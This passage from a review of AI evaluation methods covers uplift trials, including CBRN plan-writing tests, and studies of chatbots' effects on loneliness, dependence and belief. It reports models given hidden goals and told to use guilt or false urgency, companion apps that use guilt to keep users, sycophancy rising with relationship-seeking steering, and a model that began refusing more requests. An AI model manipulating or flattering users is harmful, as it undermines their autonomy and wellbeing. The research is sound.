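Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates, and *b* is 0.84 for 80% power. For a two-sided test, *a* is 1.96 at a threshold of 0.05 and 2.81 at the stricter threshold of 0.005. Starting from Active Site's control rate of 6.6%, the formula gives these numbers per group:

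| Rise to detect | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points (to 21.6%) | 84 | 142 |
| 5 percentage points (to 11.6%) | 519 | 880 |

Detecting an effect one third as large takes about six times as many people. A rise of 5 percentage points, or 50 more successes per 1,000 people who try, could still matter a great deal if the outcome is a proxy for a catastrophe. But a trial able to detect it at the 0.05 threshold would need 1,038 people, nearly seven times as many as Active Site recruited.

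A better outcome measure can reduce that number. When 94% of people fail, recording only whether they finished everything gives someone who failed at the last step the same score as someone who never started. Scoring every step uses much more of what participants did. Letting people attempt each stage even if they had failed the one before, which Active Site did not always allow, would also help. A team that wants to rely on step scores should pre-register them as its main outcome.

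### Problems that practitioners report

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. The paper describes nine problems and nine possible remedies. The table covers four of the problems and adds what Active Site did about each.

| Problem | Effect on the result | Proposed remedy | Active Site |
|---|---|---|---|
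| The model changes during the trial | Participants may not all get the same treatment | The provider guarantees a fixed, numbered version until the trial ends | Added two new models partway through |
| People in the control group already use AI in daily life | A group without AI no longer represents normal conditions | Researchers agree on standard control groups and state which tools the AI replaces | Allowed the internet but blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results |
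| Participants differ in how well they use AI | The result may reflect their skill more than the model | Measure skill beforehand, balance the groups, train everyone or adjust the analysis | Trained everyone for four hours |
| AI, or tips from it, leak into the control group | The measured effect shrinks | Block websites, monitor use, keep the groups apart and let people admit violations without penalty | Blocked websites and used separate rooms; 4 of 76 reported some AI use |

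Leakage can sharply increase the number of participants a trial needs. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 6.6% to 21.6%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it and gets the full benefit. The control group's success rate rises to 9.6%, and the measured effect falls from 15 percentage points to 12. The trial would then need 143 people per group instead of 84 to detect the effect.

Freezing the model is the cleanest remedy in the table, but researchers can't do it without the provider's cooperation. One practitioner said that a model began refusing more requests while the team was still designing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the trial measures access to a changing set of models. Policymakers may want that measurement, since real users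 get updates too, but nobody could repeat the trial exactly.

How much participants' skill with AI matters depends partly on the question the trial is meant to answer. Another practitioner distinguished how well people use AI today from how well they will use the same model a few years after its release. A trial with beginners measures the first, but a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know the second. More training would narrow the gap between them. In Active Site's AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging people to use AI more may not be enough.

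Researchers can't hide from participants whether they have AI. The control group may try less hard because it feels disadvantaged, and the AI group may give up early because it trusts a wrong answer. Researchers can still keep scorers from knowing which group each participant was in, as Active Site did.

Only one of the 16 practitioners worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about trials inside companies, which often inform release decisions directly. Outsiders also can't easily check those trials. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that Anthropic's biology trials with experts are not standardised and that nobody else can replicate them.

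### When people refuse to work without AI

Two METR trials of software developers show how quickly a control group can become hard to recruit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

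The next trial began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that, with AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable because more developers than before declined to take part, as they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

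Holding back tasks biases the result even though the assignment is random. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If she withholds two of those four, the measured saving will be 12.5%. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and assigning tasks instead of letting developers choose them. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Paskov and colleagues suggest staggered product launches, in which some customers get a tool months before others for reasons unrelated to who they are. This seems the most promising idea for ordinary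 products because nobody has to give up a tool they already have. It wouldn't work for measuring misuse, since a company can't launch a dangerous capability to study its effects.

Surveys are cheaper than trials but much less reliable. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. The developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, so survey estimates need checking against measured times.

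### Newer trials and the choice of comparison

If people can't or won't work without AI, researchers can compare a new model with an older one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes such a trial, in which ten novices used Beam, a new model, and ten used the existing model Kimi K3 to plan a hypothetical biological task on paper. The developer wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available.

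The trial had no group without AI, so it could not show what the report concludes, that neither model gives novices material help. If both models had helped greatly and equally, the two groups would still have scored the same. With ten people in each group and one extreme result, the trial could also have missed a large difference between the models.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a large cumulative effect, a problem that one practitioner in Paskov and colleagues' study likened to boiling a frog. If each of five successive models raised novices' success rate by 3 percentage points, each trial would probably find no significant difference, even though the total rise would be 15 points. Developers who use an older model as the comparison should occasionally run a trial against a group without AI, even if that group is hard to recruit.

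A larger study kept that comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested a model before release for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. People with a little scientific training wrote plans for imaginary attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The study confirmed a material improvement in only one of the four areas, radiological. Because it used written plans, its outcome was closer to Zhang and colleagues' than to Active Site's.

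The Amazon study also aimed to separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, but no group revised its plans without the model. Most people's second drafts are better than their first, so the model's effect on the revisions can't be separated from that of another day's work. Asking the control group to come back and revise its plans on a second day would fix this.

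### Significance tests or descriptions of behaviour

Researchers disagree about what a protocol for these studies should require. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines, drawn largely from medicine, psychology and economics. These include pre-registering one main outcome, tracking who uses AI, reporting harms and sharing data. For new claims that AI has an effect, the paper recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05, because the field is young and a false finding could set a bad precedent. It allows a looser threshold for repeat studies and for very large pre-registered ones. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

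Medicine already has reporting rules that cover part of this. CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, and SPIRIT is its counterpart for the plan researchers write beforehand. Both have extensions for medical AI, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, which cover matters such as the system's version and how people interact with it. The guidelines call for researchers to publish a completed copy of one of these checklists, but note that both extensions assume a medical setting and a product that stays the same. STREAM's criteria, described earlier, are for benchmarks, so they don't fill this gap.

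Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory take nearly the opposite view in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). They conclude that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense" for uplift studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They want researchers to record in detail what participants do, where they go wrong and how they respond to the AI's mistakes. The team ran a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five with AI finished a routine three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

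In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly instructed people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Based on these observations, the team suggests that developers could limit misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

The Los Alamos approach is therefore more useful for a developer deciding where to put safeguards, but much less useful for deciding whether a model needs stronger ones at all. The Los Alamos team says that regulators don't currently face a "go/no-go" choice that needs a single answer, but several companies have promised stronger protections once a model gives novices significant help, and Amazon used its results in deciding on safeguards and release. Such decisions require knowing how large the effect is and how much of it could be due to chance. The team's rule for choosing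 a sample size doesn't provide either. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the rule gives a sample of about 100 people in the AI group. That is enough for a 63% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens 1% of the time, but seeing one wouldn't show whether AI caused it.

The 0.005 threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed dangers more common. With 84 people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 points at the 0.05 threshold, but only about 49% at 0.005. If a company could treat "not significant" as permission to release, a stricter threshold would make permission easier to get, and so would a smaller trial. A busy official is likely to remember the threshold, even though the guidelines tell researchers to treat p-values as a matter of degree and to publish effect sizes with confidence intervals.

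Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety studies should worry more about missed dangers than false alarms. They recommend 95% power at the 0.05 threshold. Detecting a 15-point rise then takes 137 people per group, about as many as the 142 needed for 80% power at 0.005. So for about the same money, a team can get more protection against either missed dangers or false alarms. Higher power seems the better choice for a decision about catastrophic misuse. The stricter threshold is easier to defend for a claim that an AI product makes nurses or programmers more productive, since a false claim could lead employers to waste money on the product.

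They also recommend equivalence testing, which requires a developer to show that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a trial too small to detect anything would fail. Active Site's interval for the main outcome ran up to a risk ratio of 2.62. A regulator could have accepted that result as reassuring if the limit had been a fivefold increase, but not if it had been a doubling.

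Choosing the limit is hard. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example, but that would be impossible on Active Site's cell-growing task, where 55% of the control group succeeded. A limit in percentage points would work better for common outcomes, and a ratio for rare ones. The company or regulator that will act on the result should set the limit before the trial starts. A trial that tests against a limit can still describe how participants work, because researchers can keep chat logs and watch them, as the Active Site and Los Alamos teams did.

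### Combining results from different trials

One trial rarely settles a question, so researchers try to combine several. This is difficult even when the outcome is a familiar one, such as a school mark. The table shows three invented examples of randomised trials of AI tutors. It gives their effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so that results from different tests can be compared.

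| Invented trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Teachers lead every session with the tutor at a primary school | Maths scores rise by 0.25 standard deviations |
| B | Secondary pupils may use a different tutor at home, and one in five does | Maths scores rise by 0.05 standard deviations |
| C | University students use a third tutor while doing their coursework | Final grades fall by 0.30 standard deviations |

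The average effect is zero, which does not describe any of the three trials. They differ in the tutor, the students' ages, the outcome, the teachers' role and how many students used the tutor. If only the students who used the tutor in trial B benefited, they gained 0.25 standard deviations on average, as much as the students in trial A. A trial can therefore find a small effect because the tutor is poor or because students did not use it, and a school would need to respond differently in each case.

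The 33 guidelines recommend reporting effect sizes consistently and sharing each participant's data so that others can pool the results. This would help, but it can't make different treatments comparable. Researchers would also need to report how much each person used the AI, and some trials would have to share a design. Several school districts could test the same AI tutor for the same number of weeks with the same exam. A second team could repeat Active Site's laboratory tasks with newer models and a new control group, which would show whether AI now helps more and whether two laboratories get the same result without AI.

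## Studies of wellbeing, belief and dependence

A chatbot may make people lonelier, change their political views or leave them unable to manage without it. These effects are much harder to measure than the results of a laboratory skills trial, where researchers can check whether the cells grew. The effects may take weeks to appear, and researchers often have to rely on what people report about themselves.

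### Interaction harms

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) use "interaction harms" to mean harms that develop through repeated exchanges with an AI system. Their examples include unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, manipulation, and over-reliance (trusting a system more than it deserves). They argue that current tests miss these harms because the tests are static, assume one kind of user and often lack validity.

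A static test examines only one answer to one prompt. The message "I'm always here for you" is kind when a chatbot sends it once, but may make things worse if repeated every night to someone who has stopped seeing friends. Some behaviour also appears only after several turns. Models are more likely to express emotions or claim a relationship with the user later in a conversation than in their first reply.

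Models also adapt their answers to the user. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which models responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. A judge can label a reply as manipulative from its wording, but that label isn't a valid measure of the reply's effect, because only a study of people can show whether it changed anyone's mind.

One proposal sets out three design principles for these studies. Testers should build scenarios around what users want and how they use the system, such as delegating a task or chatting with no particular aim. They should trace how the model's behaviour leads to a measurable change in the person. When deciding how to involve people, they should weigh realism against control and cost. Chat logs show real use but are private and rarely establish causes, while experiments can establish causes but are expensive and artificial.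 This advice is sound, but it is not a protocol, because two teams could follow it and still use different questionnaires over different periods.

### The MIT–OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned them to nine conditions. These combined three versions of the chatbot (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the participant liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

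By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

The differences between the versions were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients compared with text were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging voice. Voice users also scored lower on emotional dependence. But these figures are adjusted for the time people spent chatting, which the voice had changed. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and text users 4.4, so someone who chatted for six minutes was typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group. If keen users tend to be lonelier, the adjustment makes the voice look better than it is. Comparing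 the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, would avoid this.

The study took its baseline measure of dependence after a week of use, so that baseline included any dependence that formed in the first few days.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the MIT–OpenAI trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This does not establish that longer use caused these outcomes, because the trial randomly assigned which chatbot participants got but largely let them choose how long to use it. Their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28.

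Heavy chatbot users can be lonelier than other people even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely. Half of the lonely people become heavy users because they want company, compared with one in eight of the others. Then 100 of the 200 heavy users are lonely, compared with 100 of the other 800 people.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
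|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Light users | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |

Heavy users are four times as likely to be lonely, although the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness. A company that looked only at its usage logs and a survey could easily conclude that it was harming its customers. It could also miss a real harm if sociable people used the chatbot heavily for work, because they would lower the rate of loneliness among heavy users.

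Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, removes some of the problem but can't account for events during the study. For example, a participant whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

Following people for longer doesn't solve this either. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of chatbots for companionship to lower wellbeing among users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. The researchers surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. They corrected statistically for the dropouts, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left. It also can't show whether using chatbots for companionship lowered wellbeing or unhappy people kept using them for it.

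Researchers could randomise the dose by asking some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty, then comparing the groups as assigned.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute randomised how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with users. They created five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by altering its internal activations. The warmest version expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. Users can't easily undo this kind of change by asking for a different style, as they could if the model had only been instructed in a prompt.

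The researchers recruited 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population on age, sex and race, to each talk to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

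| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A developer who chose a version based on first conversations would overestimate how much people would like the warm one a month later. The moderately warm version produced the most attachment. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway from the unaltered Llama to that version.

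The two health results are more informative than a typical finding of "no effect" because their intervals are narrow, unlike the one for Active Site's main outcome. The intervals rule out all but a very small average difference between warm and cold chatbots over four weeks, but a few people could still have been seriously harmed, or both kinds of chatbot could have caused the same harm.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. About 23% showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show it. Because the pattern is based on trends in people's ratings, not clinical diagnoses, the findings justify further study but don't establish how many people are addicted.

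Some of the effect may be due to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, rather than warmth. Increasing the model's relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% between two settings just outside the range used in the trial. Testing a version that was warm but willing to disagree would help separate the two effects.

### Chatbots compared with what?

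Studies of chatbots and loneliness seem to contradict one another, largely because they make different comparisons. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to a chatbot on each of seven days. Loneliness fell by about 7.6 points from an average of 36.6. This is evidence of short-term relief, but a phone call might provide the same relief. Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring.

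SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports on a University of British Columbia trial in which nearly 300 new students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely than the journal writers. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a chatbot with word games. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness among the 183 participants. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

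Product design matters too. An app tested in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) encouraged students to take steps such as thanking someone in person. Loneliness fell faster among its users than in the control group, and after six weeks their positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations higher.

Researchers can study how AI affects people who already use it by taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with software blocking more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, and the fourteen-day group also reported seeing more people in person. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so the result doesn't depend on their treating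 it as a friend. Some wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI.

This result is probably the best evidence so far that ordinary use can displace human contact, but the effect is small and its p-value was 0.028. Broader wellbeing didn't change. Participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. However, only 66% of the one-day group answered that survey, compared with 76% of the fourteen-day group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

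### Political persuasion

Belief change is easier to study, because one conversation can produce it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults took part in three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

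The average effect was about 9 points. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a study that measured only the immediate effect would overstate the lasting change.

Models were most persuasive when told to give many facts, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. The researchers used a model to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81% as accurate. The accuracy of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on information. But inaccuracy didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

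These experiments measure how persuasive a model can be with a cooperative, paid participant. They can't show how often it tries to persuade people in ordinary use, or how many people would stay for nine minutes of argument about housing policy without payment. A change in stated opinion also doesn't always lead to action, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, and found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well.

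### Harmful manipulation

A test of manipulation has to examine how a model changed someone's mind as well as whether it did, because persuasion can be honest. Google DeepMind researchers separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and whether people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

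Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no such instructions. A control group read cards that also argued for one side. Participants could then act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

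In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it did not. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people, and both were more effective than the cards on most measures. A developer who counted only the tactics would have expected the instructed version to be much more effective.

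Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, but this doesn't show that they backfire. Nobody randomised the tactics within a conversation, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't assume that results from one country apply to the others.

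The efficacy figures aren't comparable with those from the persuasion experiments. Akbulut and colleagues compared the chatbot with one-sided cards, which makes it look less powerful than a comparison with no persuasion would. They also counted how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale or strengthened an existing view, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the movement in points. If a chatbot argues for a policy, the first method counts someone who moves from 45 to 55 but not someone who moves from 5 to 45, which is four times as far.

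### Choosing a measure

Some outcomes have established questionnaires, but even studies that use the same one may not report comparable results.

| Outcome | Available measure | Do these studies share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | The eight-item UCLA loneliness scale, an established questionnaire | Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues both use it, but the latter merge it with other scales |
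| Dependence | Questions adapted from research on relationships and on compulsive use of technology | No |
| Belief change | Ratings from 0 to 100 before and after, with wording specific to each issue | The ratings are similar, but the control groups and summaries differ |
| Over-reliance | Self-report, or the share of bad advice that people follow | No |
| Loss of skill | Existing exams or work tests, taken without AI | None of the trials above tested it |

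Researchers can compare results from an established scale with decades of earlier research, but the scale may miss something specific to chatbots. For example, a questionnaire about dependence on a partner has no questions about what happens when a company changes the model overnight. Researchers can add questions about this, but they have to check that the answers are stable and predict real difficulties. The best choice for now is to use an established scale unchanged, publish its score separately, and add new questions.

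A test of over-reliance has to include both good and bad advice. A customer who always follows the pharmacy chatbot may have noticed that it is usually right, but if she follows its planted mistakes as readily as its correct answers, she is relying on it too much. To measure loss of skill, researchers would have to test people without AI before and after several months of using it, and compare them with a group that had kept practising without it. Participants in the deactivation trial reported feeling more competent two weeks after their break, but nobody tested whether they were.

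Self-reports can differ from behaviour. At the same follow-up, the fourteen-day group reported much less AI use than the one-day group, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in recorded use was not significant.

Behaviour can also be an ambiguous sign of attachment. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Some may only have been polite, although people were about twice as likely to do it after a month as after a single conversation. Time spent in an app is even less reliable as a sign of attachment. The review of AI companions cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps used tactics such as guilt to stop users leaving, and these tactics increased engagement.

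### Teenagers and people in distress

These trials often leave out the people most at risk. Both UK research teams recruited only adults. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* (Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser, 2026) reviews studies of people aged 11 to 24, but it covers apps meant to improve mental health. Findings about such apps may not apply to a fourteen-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every night.

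There is more evidence on chatbots as treatment for adults. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a meta-analysis of 18 studies with 3,477 people, in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.26 standard deviations and of anxiety by 0.19. The comparison groups ranged from books to waiting lists, and a chatbot is likely to look better against a waiting list than against a book. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. This design is more informative because it separates the effect of the therapy from the effect of having any chatbot to talk to.

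*The Digital Mirror* discusses a month-long trial of a therapy chatbot with 210 patients. A trial of this size can detect an average improvement but can't reliably detect rare, serious harms. Even if all 210 patients had used the chatbot, a harm that affects one user in 200 would have had about a 35% chance of not appearing in the trial.

### Simulated users and model judges

Testers can look for interaction harms more cheaply by running conversations of ten or twenty turns with simulated users and having a model judge the chatbot's replies. The judge might count how often the chatbot claims to have feelings or discourages the user from seeing friends. Testers can run thousands of these conversations overnight and see how the behaviour changes from turn to turn.

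Testers who want to use the results in place of a human study need to know that a model behaves the same way with simulated users as with real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues compared the two, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users. Testers also need to know that the behaviour predicts an effect on people, and in the same studies the number of manipulative tactics predicted that effect poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that testers can use a behaviour as an inexpensive warning sign once a study has linked it to an effect on people. They cite a 2025 test of human-like behaviour that researchers validated with human participants.

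A model used as a judge also needs to be checked against human ratings. The Google DeepMind team compared its judge with human ratings of 499 replies on public policy, and then used it only for that subject. In the UK persuasion experiments, the fact-checking model's scores correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers, at 0.84. But a judge that scored every claim exactly ten points higher than the fact-checkers did would still correlate perfectly with them, so testers should also report the average difference between the two sets of scores.

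Simulated users are most attractive where a human study would be dangerous, such as a test of how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager. They can reveal replies that no suicidal teenager should receive, but not how months of milder replies would affect a real one.

### Consent, deception and stopping rules

The EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and no ethics committee should let an experiment cause such harm deliberately. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small stakes, such as a bonus of about £3. Their results are evidence that the model can influence minor decisions, but it is uncertain how far they apply to decisions about someone's life savings.

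Telling participants everything beforehand can ruin a study of manipulation, because people who know a chatbot has a hidden goal will be on their guard. The Google DeepMind team invented the charities, investment funds and supplements, and prevented participants from looking them up. Afterwards, everyone saw a video explaining the deception and had to take a quiz on it. The quiz is worth copying, since participants can click past a written explanation without reading it. Studies of political persuasion should also correct any false claims, because part of the persuasive effect can last for a month.

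In the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, but they used it only for technical problems. The team also monitored participants' welfare, gave them educational material every week and explained the research at the end. A button is a sensible minimum, but it depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and someone becoming dependent on a chatbot may not notice because they enjoy using it so much.

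A protocol should include stopping rules that don't depend on the participant. For example, a short weekly depression questionnaire could trigger a call from a clinician if the score rises by an agreed amount, and the clinician could withdraw the person from the study without loss of pay. A separate rule should halt the whole trial if serious problems become more common in one group, and someone outside the research team should apply it. A trial that measures depression only at the start and end can't use either rule in time.

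Taking AI away from participants, as Zhao and colleagues did, avoids exposing anyone to more of a suspected harm. But it poses risks for people who depend on a chatbot for emotional support, so researchers should ask participants about such dependence before blocking access. Excluding these people would protect them, but the study would then provide little evidence about the users who worry regulators most.

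## Assessing and monitoring impacts after release

Some effects of an AI system appear only after release, because they fall on people who never use it or depend on how many organisations adopt it. For example, recruiters use a hiring tool that ranks job applications, but applicants bear most of the risk. A test with a single employer also could not reveal what happens when many employers adopt the tool. Suppose it wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in twenty. If ten employers use ten unrelated tools with that error rate, almost no qualified applicant who applies to all ten will be wrongly rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same tool, and it treats an application the same way each time, one in twenty will be rejected by every employer.

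Organisations can try to foresee such effects in an impact assessment and then monitor what happens. Unlike red-teaming, impact assessment already has a full International Standard.

### The steps of ISO/IEC 42005

The standard is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), which offers guidance on a process. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the standard does not require certification.

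An organisation first documents how it will carry out assessments and connects them with its other risk reviews. It decides when to assess, what to cover and who is responsible. It then sets a scale for rating impacts and thresholds for sensitive uses (those that could seriously harm people) and restricted uses (those that a law, policy or contract limits). Next, it carries out the assessment, analyses and reports the results, gets approval, and keeps the assessment under review. The written assessment covers the system's purpose, data and models, where people will use it, whom it may affect, its benefits and harms, foreseeable misuse, and the planned remedies.

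In the final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC recommended considering a new assessment whenever the system's users, data, performance or legal setting change, and completing it before making the change. An employer that extends a tool from office jobs to care work should therefore reassess first. The draft also allowed a short preliminary assessment to decide whether a full one is necessary. This saves effort, but the organisation writes its own definition of "high-risk" and can make it narrow enough to avoid a full assessment.

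### Article 27 and a hiring tool

The EU AI Act makes a similar assessment compulsory for some organisations that use high-risk systems, separately from the testing duties it places on model developers. *Article 27*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the legal text, requires it of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that ranks job applicants with AI is covered, but an ordinary supermarket using the same tool is not. This difference is hard to justify from the applicants' point of view, since they face the same risk from both.

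The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It now applies from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Under the amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already in service on that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A council that installs its tool in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply.

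The table shows the six things an assessor must write, with entries for an invented council that receives 2,000 applications in each of six recruitment rounds a year.

| Required by Article 27 | The council's entry | Judgement left to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| How the organisation will use the system | The tool ranks applications for office jobs, and recruiters read the top 200 | Little, because this is mostly factual |
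| For how long and how often | Six rounds a year for two years | Little |
| People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, especially those with career breaks, disabilities or foreign qualifications | Which groups to single out |
| Specific risks of harm | The tool ranks people with career breaks too low | How likely and how severe the harm is |
| Human oversight | Recruiters also read 100 low-ranked applications, chosen at random | How much checking is enough |
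| Measures if the harm occurs | Suspend the tool, reread the applications, answer complaints within 14 days | How much evidence of harm triggers them |

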